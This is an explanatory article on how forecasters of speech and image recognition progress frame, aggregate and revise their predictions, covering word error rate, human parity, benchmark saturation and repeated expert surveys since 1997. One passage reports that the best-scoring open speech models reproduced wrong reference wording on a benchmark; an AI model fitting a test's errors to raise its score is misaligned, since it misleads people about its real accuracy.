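# How Forecasters of Machine Perception Revise Their Expectations After Benchmark Progress

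## Perception benchmarks and the forecasts made about them

Machine perception is the recognition of speech, images and video by computers. A speech recogniser turns a recording into text, an image classifier names the object in a photograph, and a video classifier names the action in a clip. Nearly all current systems are neural networks, programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers by running the program on many examples and adjusting them to bring its outputs closer to the right answers.

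Researchers follow progress mostly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers, used to score and compare systems. The test items should not appear in the training data, because a system trained on them could score well from memory. Because the items do not change, scores from different years are comparable, and forecasters can extrapolate the trend in the best scores. Speech recognition has an unusually long record of forecasts. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports on a survey that has asked speech researchers a common core of questions every six years since 1997.

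### Word error rate

The usual score for a transcript is its word error rate, or WER. The scoring program lines up the system's transcript with a reference transcript of the words actually spoken, in whichever way needs the fewest corrections. It then counts the words wrongly replaced (S, for substitutions), the words missing (D, for deletions) and the words added (I, for insertions). The formula in NIST's *ASR Metrics*, a slide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the sum by N, the number of words in the reference:

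WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says the ten words "please call my sister before the train leaves at noon", and the system writes "please call my sister before the rain leaves noon". It has replaced one word and missed another, so S = 1, D = 1 and I = 0, and the WER is 2/10, or 20%. A lower WER is better. Added words increase the numerator but not the denominator, so a system that fills silences with invented text can have a WER above 100%.

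Word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017), an essay on the errors recognisers still made at the time, uses the example "let's meet up Tuesday". Transcribing "Tuesday" as "today" is one error in four words, a WER of 25%. Dropping "up" also gives a WER of 25%, although it doesn't change the day of the meeting.

A WER also depends on how the scorer tidies the texts before counting errors. Beaver (2022) points out in *Is AI at Human Parity Yet?* that a scoring program may treat "Apt." and "Apartment" as different words. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems. Its maintainers remove punctuation, capitalisation and fillers such as "um", and standardise numbers and spellings, before comparing texts. Two WERs for the same recordings are comparable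 only if both scorers tidied the texts in the same way.

### Four benchmarks

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (Godfrey and Holliman, 1993) describes about 2,400 calls among 543 speakers from across the United States, totaling about 260 hours. An automatic operator connected each caller with another volunteer, proposed a topic and recorded the two voices on separate channels. The Switchboard scores that researchers quote come from a much smaller test set of 40 calls, which dates from 2000. It is usually paired with CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, whose more casual speech is harder to transcribe.

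LibriSpeech is easier material, consisting of volunteers reading books aloud. OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus* contains about 1,000 hours of these recordings, including a "clean" test set and a more challenging one called "other", each a little over five hours long.

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into classes by the object they show. The version that matters for forecasting is the annual competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes as having 1,000 classes, more than a million training photographs and 100,000 test photographs. Because a photograph may contain several things, a system may name five classes per photograph. The top-5 error is the share of photographs whose official label is not among the five.

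Qualcomm's *Something-Something v. 2 Dataset* contains 220,847 short videos of people performing simple actions with everyday objects, sorted under 174 labels such as "Pushing something from left to right". The name comes from the blank in each label, which the person filming could fill with any object. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues designed the first version, described in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (2017), because systems could often guess the label in older video collections from a single frame, such as swimming from a picture of a pool. One frame of a cup on a table does not show whether a hand is pushing it left or right.

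### Human baseline, parity and saturation

A raw score means little to an outsider, so researchers compare it with a human baseline, the score people get on the same test under stated conditions. The baseline depends heavily on those conditions. Russakovsky and colleagues measured two people on ImageNet. One practised on 500 photographs, labelled 1,500 test photographs at about one a minute, and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of the second person's errors came from not noticing that the right class was on the list.

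Human parity means that a system's score equals or beats the human baseline on a named test. Beaver's definition likewise limits the claim to "the tested corpus". *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) announced parity in this sense on Switchboard. For ImageNet, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94% against the 5.1% human baseline, but warned that this did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

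The date of parity depends on which human baseline is used. If the ImageNet figure had come from the less practised person, the 2014 competition winner, with an error rate of 6.7%, would already have beaten it by a wide margin. Russakovsky and colleagues also calculated a joint error rate for the two people, counting a photograph as correct if either of them labelled it correctly. On the 204 photographs that both had labelled, the joint error was 2.4%, which no winner beat until 2017. That comparison is rough, since those photographs were also easier than average for the machine. Speech baselines vary too. On CallHome, Xiong and colleagues reported an error rate of 11.3% for professional transcribers, while *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reported 6.8% for one transcriber.

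After parity, a benchmark may reach saturation, where scores are so near the best possible that further progress no longer shows on the test. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning top-5 errors on ImageNet as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. A forecaster who in 2015 had extrapolated the past improvement of several percentage points a year would have predicted a negative error rate by 2017.

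Even a system that made no mistakes would usually get an imperfect score, because the answer key has mistakes in it. Russakovsky and colleagues judged about 0.3% of their 1,500 photographs to have wrong labels. The problem can be larger in speech. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) had four speech models check the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli, a benchmark of European Parliament speeches, and marked the places where all four disagreed with the reference in the same way. Human annotators had found the same mistake in 93% of the cases the researchers could check. Roughly 3% of the reference words were affected, which implies that a system writing down exactly what the speakers said would get a WER of about 3%. A system could get a much lower WER only by reproducing some of the mistakes, and the best-scoring open models in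 the study did reproduce reference wording that the audio contradicted.

A benchmark can saturate while other tests in the same field still leave room for improvement. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) reports that modern systems have reached very low error rates on LibriSpeech. But for March 2026, Srivastav and colleagues list a best average word error rate of 5.42% on eight sets of short English clips, including meetings and company earnings calls, and 7.32% on longer English recordings.

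### The forms a forecast takes

Many forecasts predict when a described capability, called a milestone, will arrive. One milestone in the speech researchers' survey is recognition accuracy equal to that of the average individual human transcriber. Respondents write down a year or "never". Such a question is easy to answer and covers things no benchmark measures, but it is somewhat vague about what would count as reaching the milestone.

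Other forecasts instead give the score expected by a fixed date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews one such survey, which had 421 respondents and included no speech or image tests. On OSWorld, a set of simple tasks on a computer desktop, the best score at the time of the survey was 24.5%. The median forecast for 2025 was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. On RE-Bench, another test in the survey, some respondents forecast scores above the highest attainable average of about 1.82, probably because they had not considered that there was a limit.

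A median forecast of 60% doesn't show how confident the forecasters were. A score of 72.6% is unremarkable for a forecaster who thought anything from 40% to 80% quite possible, but a serious miss for one who had ruled out everything above 65%. A forecast distribution shows this confidence by giving a probability to every possible score or date, though in practice people state only a few points on it. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* discusses a survey of AI experts in which the organisers asked for such points, some as years (when is there a 10%, a 50%, a 90% chance of this milestone?) and others as probabilities (how likely is it by 2026, or by 2036?).

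Distributions also connect scores with dates. Say the best WER on some test is 6% today, and a forecaster gives a 10% chance that it will be 4% or lower at the end of next year, a 50% chance that it will be 5% or lower, and a 90% chance that it will be 5.8% or lower. She has thereby given even odds that the milestone "a WER of 5%" will arrive by the end of next year. In symbols, if T is the date on which the record first reaches the level w, and W(t) is the record at time t, then

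P(T ≤ t) = P(W(t) ≤ w)

If the recordings and scoring rules stay the same, a record can only improve, so the two sides are equal. Someone who gives incompatible answers to the questions about dates and scores has made a mistake in at least one of them.

### Calendar dates and years ahead

A revision is a change in a forecast after new evidence. The passage of time can easily make a forecast of a milestone date look revised when it has not been. If a forecaster puts a milestone 20 years away in both 1997 and 2003, the predicted date moves from 2017 to 2023, but the predicted wait stays the same. Moore and Marxer found a similar pattern when they compared speech researchers' answers from those two years.

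Whether a later forecast date means the forecaster has changed her mind depends on the belief behind the date. Suppose that in 1997 she thought a speech recognition milestone had the same chance of arriving in every year, about 3.4%. Over 20 years that adds up to even odds (1 − 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5), so her median date was 2017. By 2003 the milestone has not arrived and she has learned nothing else. She still thinks the chance is 3.4% a year, so her median is still 20 years away. Her date has moved to 2023, but her view of speech recognition has not changed.

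Other beliefs that give the same date in 1997 drift differently:

| Belief in 1997 | Median date in 1997 | Median date in 2003, if the milestone has not arrived and nothing else is known |
|---|---|---|
| The same chance every year, about 3.4% | 2017 | 2023 |
| Equally likely at any time from 1997 to 2037 | 2017 | 2020 |
| Certain to arrive in 2017 | 2017 | 2017 |

Repeating "2017" in 2003 would be an optimistic revision for someone with the belief in the top row, since it cuts the wait from 20 years to 14, but no revision for someone with the belief in the bottom row. To identify a change of mind, one has to compare the new forecast with what the old one implies for today, given that the milestone has not yet arrived. This comparison requires the old probability distribution. When only dates are available, as in many surveys, it is sensible to give both the calendar date and the number of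 years ahead.

### The order of the work

Forecasters who want to learn from new results first record their forecast, along with a rule for deciding whether the event has happened, before the results come in. ImageNet shows why the rule has to come first. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet, the 2015 competition winner, with being the first to beat the human score, but *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had reported a better-than-human score earlier that year. The date on which machines passed people on ImageNet therefore depends on whether the forecast's rule counts any published result or only a winning entry.

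When a result arrives, a forecaster checks which test and baseline were used and how much room was left before saturation. She then measures the surprise, meaning how improbable the outcome was under the forecast made before it. For a run of yes-or-no forecasts, she can also compute the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

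The forecaster then looks for an explanation. One tool is the learning curve, which relates a system's error to the amount of its training data. If a laboratory broke a record by training on ten times as many recordings, and the error matched the curve, the result reflects the extra data, and she can keep her view of the methods. She revises her forecast last, because the size of the revision depends on both how surprising the result was and what explains it.

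## Writing down a forecast that can be checked later

A forecaster can learn from a result only if she can tell whether it is what she forecast. That depends on choices she makes at the start: how she words the question, what form the answer takes, how she combines several people's answers, whom she asks again later, and what software she uses. Any of these choices can shift a forecast by years even if nobody's beliefs change.

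### A test, a human comparison and a judge

A speech question in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) is an example of wording that leaves too much open. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked machine learning researchers when computers could do each of 32 narrow tasks. One task was to transcribe speech with "a variety of accents in a noisy environment" and do it "as well as a typical human can". The median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for a 50% chance and 20 years for a 90% chance.

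In February 2023 Patrick Levermore of the think tank Rethink Priorities judged that machines had reached this milestone. His main evidence was OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, which the company had found to perform very close to professional transcribers. He reasoned that if Whisper sometimes beats professionals, it very probably does as well as a typical person. A commenter had planned to count the milestone as unmet, believing that the standard was the best human transcribers, which systems did not seem close to matching. Another reader found Whisper's transcript of a noisy recording of accented speech worse than a typical person's, and also leaned towards "unmet".

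A forecaster who had given the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by then would have a Brier score of 0.81 on it under Levermore's verdict and 0.01 under the commenters'. Part of the dispute was a misreading, since the item does include the word "typical". But "typical" is vague too, since even the published error rates of trained transcribers on CallHome differ widely. The item also doesn't specify who decides or which recordings to use, so the reader who wanted to test Whisper had to find some. Recognisers have improved since 2023, which probably makes the verdict easier now, but the date they reached the milestone, which is what the respondents were forecasting, remains unsettled.

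A version that a judge could settle might look like this:

| Part of the question | 2016 wording | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Various accents, noisy environment | A named set of recordings, with listed accents and noise levels, that developers have not trained on |
| Human comparison | A typical human | The median word error rate of 20 untrained native speakers, who may replay each recording once |
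| Evidence | A top laboratory could do it within a year | A published result by a fixed date, with a named scoring program |
| Judge | Nobody | A named person, with a rule for what happens if nobody runs the test |

The checkable version is narrower, so a system could pass it and still fail in a crowded kitchen. The people who chose the recordings might also have chosen easy ones. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) wanted milestones that were important, easy to understand and possible to resolve, but concluded that they could not fully achieve all three at once. It seems sensible to write down both a broad and a narrow question, and to treat the answer to the narrow one as evidence about the broad one.

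The task for StarCraft, a strategy game, had the same problem as speech. Levermore and his readers disagreed about whether "the best human players" meant top professionals or the single best player. He changed his verdicts on two milestones after reading the comments. His final count was 10 of the 32 milestones reached, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the true number.

### Feasible, or achieved and public

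AI Impacts told respondents to call a task feasible if a leading, well-funded laboratory could get it working within a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. This definition keeps the forecast about technical capacity, but nobody can observe feasibility when no laboratory tries. Respondents gave a 90% chance that within six years AI would be able to beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. By February 2023 no system had publicly done so. Levermore thought this was mostly because no laboratory had made a serious attempt, so the forecast may still have been right about feasibility.

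The definition also changes when one should check a forecast. A system that exists in February 2023 shows that the task was feasible up to a year earlier. Levermore therefore compared his verdicts with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey, although 6.5 years had passed. The commenter who doubted the transcription milestone allowed that top laboratories might reach it with a year of work, which nearly concedes that it was feasible under the survey's definition.

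For their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public" to make forecasts easier to resolve. The new standard is harder to meet, because a task can be feasible before anyone achieves it and publishes the result. A forecast that is earlier than in 2016 therefore shows that respondents became more optimistic, but a later one may be due entirely to the new wording. The median date for Angry Birds, for example, moved from 2020.6 to 2022.8, which could reflect lower confidence or just the extra time respondents allowed for someone to do the work and publish it.

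### Questions that no test can settle

When no benchmark exists for a capability, a forecaster may still be able to make a checkable forecast by predicting what a panel of experts will say about it later. The Forecasting Research Institute does this for some broad questions in its monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the spring of 2026 it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, under a written definition. A speech forecaster could similarly ask what share of a panel of transcribers will say in 2030 that machines match them in noisy rooms.

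Such a question will at least get an answer, but respondents are forecasting other people's opinions. Some evidence suggests that this does little harm to accuracy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to predict the forecasts of others, and rewarded a second group for accuracy about the events themselves. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. The study could only compare them on questions that eventually resolved, so it is weaker evidence about questions that never will.

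Forecasts also need to be reported carefully. LEAP asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would pick "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist's estimate of how much of the panel will choose "rapid" is not the probability they give to rapid progress, however sure they are of the estimate. An update to *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the text after readers pointed this out.

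### Asking for a date or for a probability

Once the event is clear, there are two common ways to ask when it will happen. In the fixed-probabilities form, the respondent gets the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and fills in the number of years for each. In the fixed-years form, the respondent gets periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and fills in the probabilities. The two forms produce inconsistent answers, even though both ask for points on the same curve.

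The largest test of how a question's form affects forecasts is the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each respondent either gave years for fixed probabilities or gave probabilities for fixed years throughout. When asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, those who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the survey's best-known revision, in which the combined forecast for the same milestone moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The difference between a fixed-years survey from one year and a fixed-probabilities survey from the next would therefore mostly reflect the form of the question.

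The same gap appeared in 2016, when the median respondent to AI Impacts gave 40 years for a 50% chance, but the median probability at 40 years was only 30%. Zhang and colleagues found it again in 2019. They reported that the fixed-probabilities form made predicted waits 57% shorter, but their coefficient of −0.57 on the logarithm of the years works out to about 43%. The effect is less consistent for narrower tasks. Levermore compared ten of the 2016 tasks at the ten-year mark and found that the fixed-years form produced later forecasts for five, including speech transcription, the same forecast for three, and earlier forecasts for two.

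Nobody has shown which form gives more accurate dates, or why the two forms give different answers. One guess is that respondents take the periods on the form as a hint about what is reasonable. There is better evidence on which form distinguishes good forecasters from bad ones. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compared the two using simulated data and 1,147 participants in five surveys. The quantile format, which fixes the probabilities and asks for the values, measured people's skill more reliably. This doesn't show that its dates are more accurate, because a group can be ranked reliably even if all its members' dates are too early or too late.

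The same choice comes up for benchmark scores. A forecaster can estimate the word error rate that she is 50% sure the best system will reach by December 2027, or the chance that the best system will reach 5% by then. LEAP mostly uses the quantile format, asking for each person's 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Someone forecasting alone can use both forms and compare them. If she names 2031 as her even-odds year but gives a 35% chance of arrival by 2031, her answers contradict each other, and she still has time to reconsider them.

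### From three answers to a curve

Three points do not give a probability for every date, and a forecaster usually needs one because checks rarely fall on the dates that respondents were asked about. A full curve also helps with near misses. Suppose a forecaster gave a high chance that something would happen by 7 July and it happened on 14 July. Her answer to the single question was wrong, but a curve over all dates shows that she was a week out.

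The AI Impacts surveys fit a gamma curve to each person's answers. It gives the probability that the milestone has arrived within t years as

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Here k sets the shape, θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. With k = 1, a milestone that has not yet arrived has the same chance of arriving each year. With a larger k, that chance starts low and rises. A computer searches for the k and θ that minimise the sum of (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))² over the three answers, where pᵢ is the stated probability for year tᵢ.

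The median answers for speech transcription, treated as one person's forecast, were 10% at 5 years, 50% at 10 and 90% at 20. The best-fitting gamma curve gives roughly 12%, 49% and 92%, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot in general pass through three points. The curve gives about 15% at 5.5 years, when Levermore checked the milestone. He fitted no curve and rounded down to the last stated figure, 10%.

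Some fits are much worse. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-analysed the 2023 answers and found a respondent who had put the chance at 90% by 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting rule penalises a miss of ten percentage points equally everywhere, although going from 90% to near-certainty is a far bigger change of opinion than going from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski also tried curves that pass exactly through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed, because most of the gamma fits were acceptable. The choice of curve therefore matters little for a large survey. But someone keeping her own record has no other answers to average out a bad fit, so she should check that the curve agrees with what she wrote.

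### Averages and medians

How individual forecasts are combined matters more. Suppose five forecasters put the chance that a speech milestone arrives within ten years at 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90%. The mean is 33% and the median is 10%. The mean depends on how high the two optimists' forecasts are, but the median would stay at 10% even if they both said 100%.

Grace and colleagues take the mean of all the fitted curves at each year. For every question Adamczewski plotted, the median is lower than the mean in early years, because a few people give high probabilities to early dates and pull the mean up. In later years the median is higher, because a few sceptics still give low probabilities and pull the mean down. Using the median therefore makes the forecasts look more certain. Adamczewski used it for his own headline figure, but rated his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low".

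Another candidate is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight than the ordinary mean does. For forecasts of 1% and 10% it gives 3.2%, and if the lower one drops to 0.1% it gives 1.0%, while the ordinary mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. The method breaks down on these surveys because many respondents answer 0% or 100%, and one such answer can determine the result.

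For tracking revisions, using the same method each time probably matters more than finding the ideal one. Zhang and colleagues took the median of everyone's k and the median of everyone's θ, and drew one curve from those two numbers. By that method the 2016 answers gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2058, while Grace and colleagues get 2061 from the same survey. To avoid mistaking this difference in method for a change of mind, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 figure by their own method before comparing it with 2019. Even small corrections can matter. In the preprint of the 2023 study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) note that changes to the code and data cleaning had moved the 2022 survey's date from 2059 to 2060, a shift as large as the whole revision between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060.

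Either way of combining forecasts produces one curve, which can hide how much the forecasters disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. A record of only the group's median leaves out much of this variation, so the individual answers are worth keeping.

### The same people or a new sample

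A later survey can question the same people again, called a panel, or draw a new sample from the same kind of people. The AI Impacts surveys drew new samples, which is cheaper and keeps up with a growing field. But the average can then change because the respondents are different. The 2023 survey recruited from six publication venues, up from two in 2022. Grace and colleagues checked for this effect and found that respondents from the two original conferences held similar opinions to the rest.

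A panel compares each person's forecast with their own earlier one, but people drop out. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and could match the answers of 49. Those 49 moved their date for human-level AI from 2062 to 2076, while the new sample's date differed from the 2016 sample's by two years. With so few people, the 14-year shift was not statistically significant. The 49 were also less likely than those who did not take part again to have earned their first degree in Asia, and researchers educated there tend to give earlier dates. This difference cannot explain why the same 49 people changed their forecasts, but it makes them a less reliable guide to the field's views.

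LEAP, which aims for a panel large enough to be useful, repeated a question from its first wave for the first time in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) answered both times. They rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale whose top level, 10, is comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. A new sample would have shown the rise in the average but not these individual changes.

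Identifying who revises well requires a panel, which asks the same people the same questions over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes this case for LEAP, arguing that repeated answers may help separate real updating from noise. However, nine months is a short record, and for a question about 2040 it is too early to tell whether the people who raised their forecasts or those who lowered them were right.

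### What the software and the answer boxes do

Forecasting software can prevent forecasters from recording what they believe. In 2021 the forecasting platform Hypermind hosted a contest on four benchmarks, including the Something-Something v2 videos. On some questions its interface capped the standard deviation, a measure of a distribution's width. Suppose a forecaster expects a score of 70% on a video test, with a standard deviation of 8 points, but the software allows at most 4. Under her beliefs, a score of 78% or higher has about a 16% chance, but under the recorded forecast it has about a 2% chance, so a result of 78% would make her look more surprised than she was.

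One experienced participant asked in his notes why the maximum was so low. He later estimated a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the result on one of the language benchmarks inside his 90% interval. Unlike the platform Metaculus, the interface also did not let him combine several distributions, which is useful to someone who expects slow progress but sees a small chance of a breakthrough. Still, the cap explains only part of the misses in that contest. A separate group used software without such limits to forecast scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The score that systems reached in 2022 was already around that group's 75th percentile for 2026.

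People also like round numbers. Of the 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had a median of exactly ten years for a 50% chance, including transcribing speech, reading a text aloud like a voice actor, writing a top-forty song and winning a 5-kilometre race with a robot. Researchers probably didn't think these were all equally far off. They probably used "ten years" to mean something like "not soon, but not very far off", so a forecaster whose estimate drops from ten years to nine may well write ten again. Asking for the chance in each of the next few years makes small revisions easier to see.

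The answer "never" causes a different problem. A gamma curve always rises toward 100%, so it can't represent the view that a milestone may never arrive. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100,000,000 years. This hardly affects their results, because they average probabilities rather than years, but averaging the years gives a meaningless figure. In Adamczewski's table for the automation of all occupations, the mean wait for a 50% chance is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70 years.

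LEAP avoids this by splitting its AGI question in two. It asks how likely the event is before 2100, and when it would happen if it does. In spring 2026, the median expert answers were 80% and 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065 if the event happens. Together, these imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 50% chance by about 2057. These results are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people, but they show why a record should say whether a date assumes that the event will happen.

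Other errors come from the survey form. In the 2023 survey, some respondents typed a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, and 196 gave a milestone a lower probability of being reached by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues converted the calendar years and removed the impossible answers. A typo in the 2016 survey made the longest period in the question on human-level AI 40 years instead of 50, and they have kept 40 since then so that the answers remain comparable.

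## How expert forecasts of speech and vision have moved since 1997

Speech researchers and machine learning researchers have each answered the same questions about machine perception several times. Speech researchers do so every six years at a workshop on Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding (ASRU), and machine learning researchers have done so since 2016 in the AI Impacts surveys and the 2019 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues. Both groups gave forecasts before and after the announcement of human parity on the Switchboard benchmark in late 2016. The announcement seems to have changed their forecast dates very little.

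### Five surveys of speech researchers

Roger Moore gave attendees at the 1997 workshop twelve statements, such as "TV closed captioning is automatic and pervasive", and asked them to write down the year in which each had become or would become true, or "never". The answers were surprisingly negative, and after discussing how funding agencies might react, the attendees agreed not to publish them. Attendees in 2003 felt more secure about voicing their opinions, and Moore published both sets of results in 2005. The list had grown to thirty statements by 2015, but Moore and Marxer use the original twelve to compare all five surveys.

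| Survey | Respondents | Median date, all twelve statements | Years ahead | "Never" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% |

Respondents became more pessimistic up to 2009. The median wait they predicted grew by six years, so the median date moved later by more than the time that had passed. By 2015 the wait had nearly halved, and the median date moved earlier for the only time in the series. Moore and Marxer suggest two causes, Apple's launch of the voice assistant Siri in 2011 and the growing impact of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The survey cannot test this hypothesis because both developments fell between the same two rounds.

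A change in who attends the workshop could also move the median. Each survey draws on whoever comes that year, and nobody has matched individuals across the rounds. In 2009 Moore found no correlation between how optimistic respondents were and how long they had worked in the field, so an influx of newcomers would probably not explain the shift by itself.

Moore and Marxer describe the 2021 results as a dramatic increase in optimism, based mainly on the fall in "never" answers from 17% to 2%. The median date doesn't show a dramatic increase, since it moved from 2025 to 2030 and the expected wait shortened by only a year.

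Roughly half or more of the "never"s in every survey came from two statements that were always unlikely to come true. One is "No more need for speech research". The other is that people hoarse from talking all the time will miss work and buy keyboards as an alternative. For the other ten statements, the published shares of "never" answers average about 8% in 1997, 13% in 2003, 17% in 2009, 8% in 2015 and less than 1% in 2021. The rise and fall therefore do not depend on the two unlikely statements, although more than half of the remaining "never"s in 2015 were for a single statement about booking flights by telephone.

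The 2021 figure also comes from just 21 people. If all of them answered every statement, they wrote "never" six times, five of those for the two unlikely statements. Thirteen signed their names, a far higher share than before, which Moore and Marxer take as a sign of care. But people who sign may also be more reluctant to tell colleagues that their goal is impossible.

### Matching the average transcriber

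One of the original statements is close to what benchmarks measure: "Speech recognition accuracy equals that of the average (individual) human transcriber".

| Survey | Median date | Years ahead | "Never" | Median date implied by the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2020 | 23 | 9% | – |
| 2003 | 2030 | 27 | 19% | 2020 to 2026 |
| 2009 | 2035 | 26 | 19% | 2030 to 2036 |
| 2015 | 2030 | 15 | 4% | 2035 to 2041 |
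| 2021 | 2030 | 9 | 0% | 2030 to 2036 |

The last column shows where the previous median would fall six years later if respondents had learned nothing new. The earlier date applies if they had been certain of the year, and the later date if they had given every year the same chance. An answer inside the range could come from people who had not changed their minds.

By this measure, speech researchers became at least four years more pessimistic between 1997 and 2003. Their view did not detectably change between 2003 and 2009, and they became 5 to 11 years more optimistic between 2009 and 2015. The 2021 median lies at the early end of its range, so the revision from 2015 to 2021 was between zero and six years.

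The announcement of parity on Switchboard falls in that last period, so the largest revision came before it. The median date was the same in the last survey before the announcement and the first survey after it. The share of "never" answers fell from 4% to zero, but that could be chance. If 4% of all speech researchers still thought "never" in 2021, a random group of 21 would include none of them about 42% of the time (0.96²¹ ≈ 0.42). The fall from 19% in 2009 is much harder to explain by chance.

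The date may have stayed the same for several reasons. The statement names no test, so respondents who had every kind of recording in mind would not have counted success on telephone calls as enough. In 2015, some respondents had already commented that companies were claiming human-level performance on particular tasks, and one gave 2013 as the date, but the median answer was still 2030. Speech researchers were apparently discounting such claims before the most famous one appeared. They may also have doubted the human baseline, since published error rates for professional transcribers vary widely.

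Respondents' preference for round numbers could also hide a revision. Of the thirty medians in the 2021 survey, fourteen are either 2025 or 2030, and in each of the first four surveys the answers cluster at 2050. Extreme answers have little effect on the medians, however. The latest date given for this statement was the year 5000, in the 2009 survey, and Moore and Marxer allow that some people may have answered whimsically.

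### What people will use and what engineers will build

The other statements cover the public's use of speech technology and the methods inside it. Two of the statements about methods, which Moore added in 2003, predict that most recognisers will completely abandon a standard technique, the hidden Markov model in one and the n-gram model in the other. A hidden Markov model represents speech as a chain of short states, roughly pieces of sounds. It assigns a probability to each step from one state to the next and to the audio each state produces. An n-gram model predicts a word from the few words before it, using counts from a large collection of text.

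| Statement, shortened | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs come with dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Automatic TV captions are everywhere | 2010 | 2012 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Voice control is as common in cars as power windows | 2007 | 2012 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Booking flights by voice over the phone is the norm | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
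| Machines transcribe courts and parliaments | 2020 | 2020 | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| A caller can talk to a machine for ten minutes without realising it | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Most recognisers have abandoned hidden Markov models | – | 2040 | 2033 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Most recognisers have abandoned n-gram models | – | 2100 | 2045 | 2030 | 2030 |

(The 1997 figure for captions is doubtful. Both of Moore and Marxer's papers list it as 2010 and also as three years ahead, which would be 2000.)

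The forecast dates for everyday use mostly moved later. Voice control in cars was forecast to be 9 to 11 years away in all five surveys, so its expected date moved from 2007 to 2030. Better accuracy could bring such dates forward only so far, because the public also has to want the product. In 2015, 41% of respondents thought that booking flights by voice over the phone would never be the norm, and some pointed out that people prefer websites. Others commented that speech technology might work well but lose to alternatives that perform better or offer more privacy.

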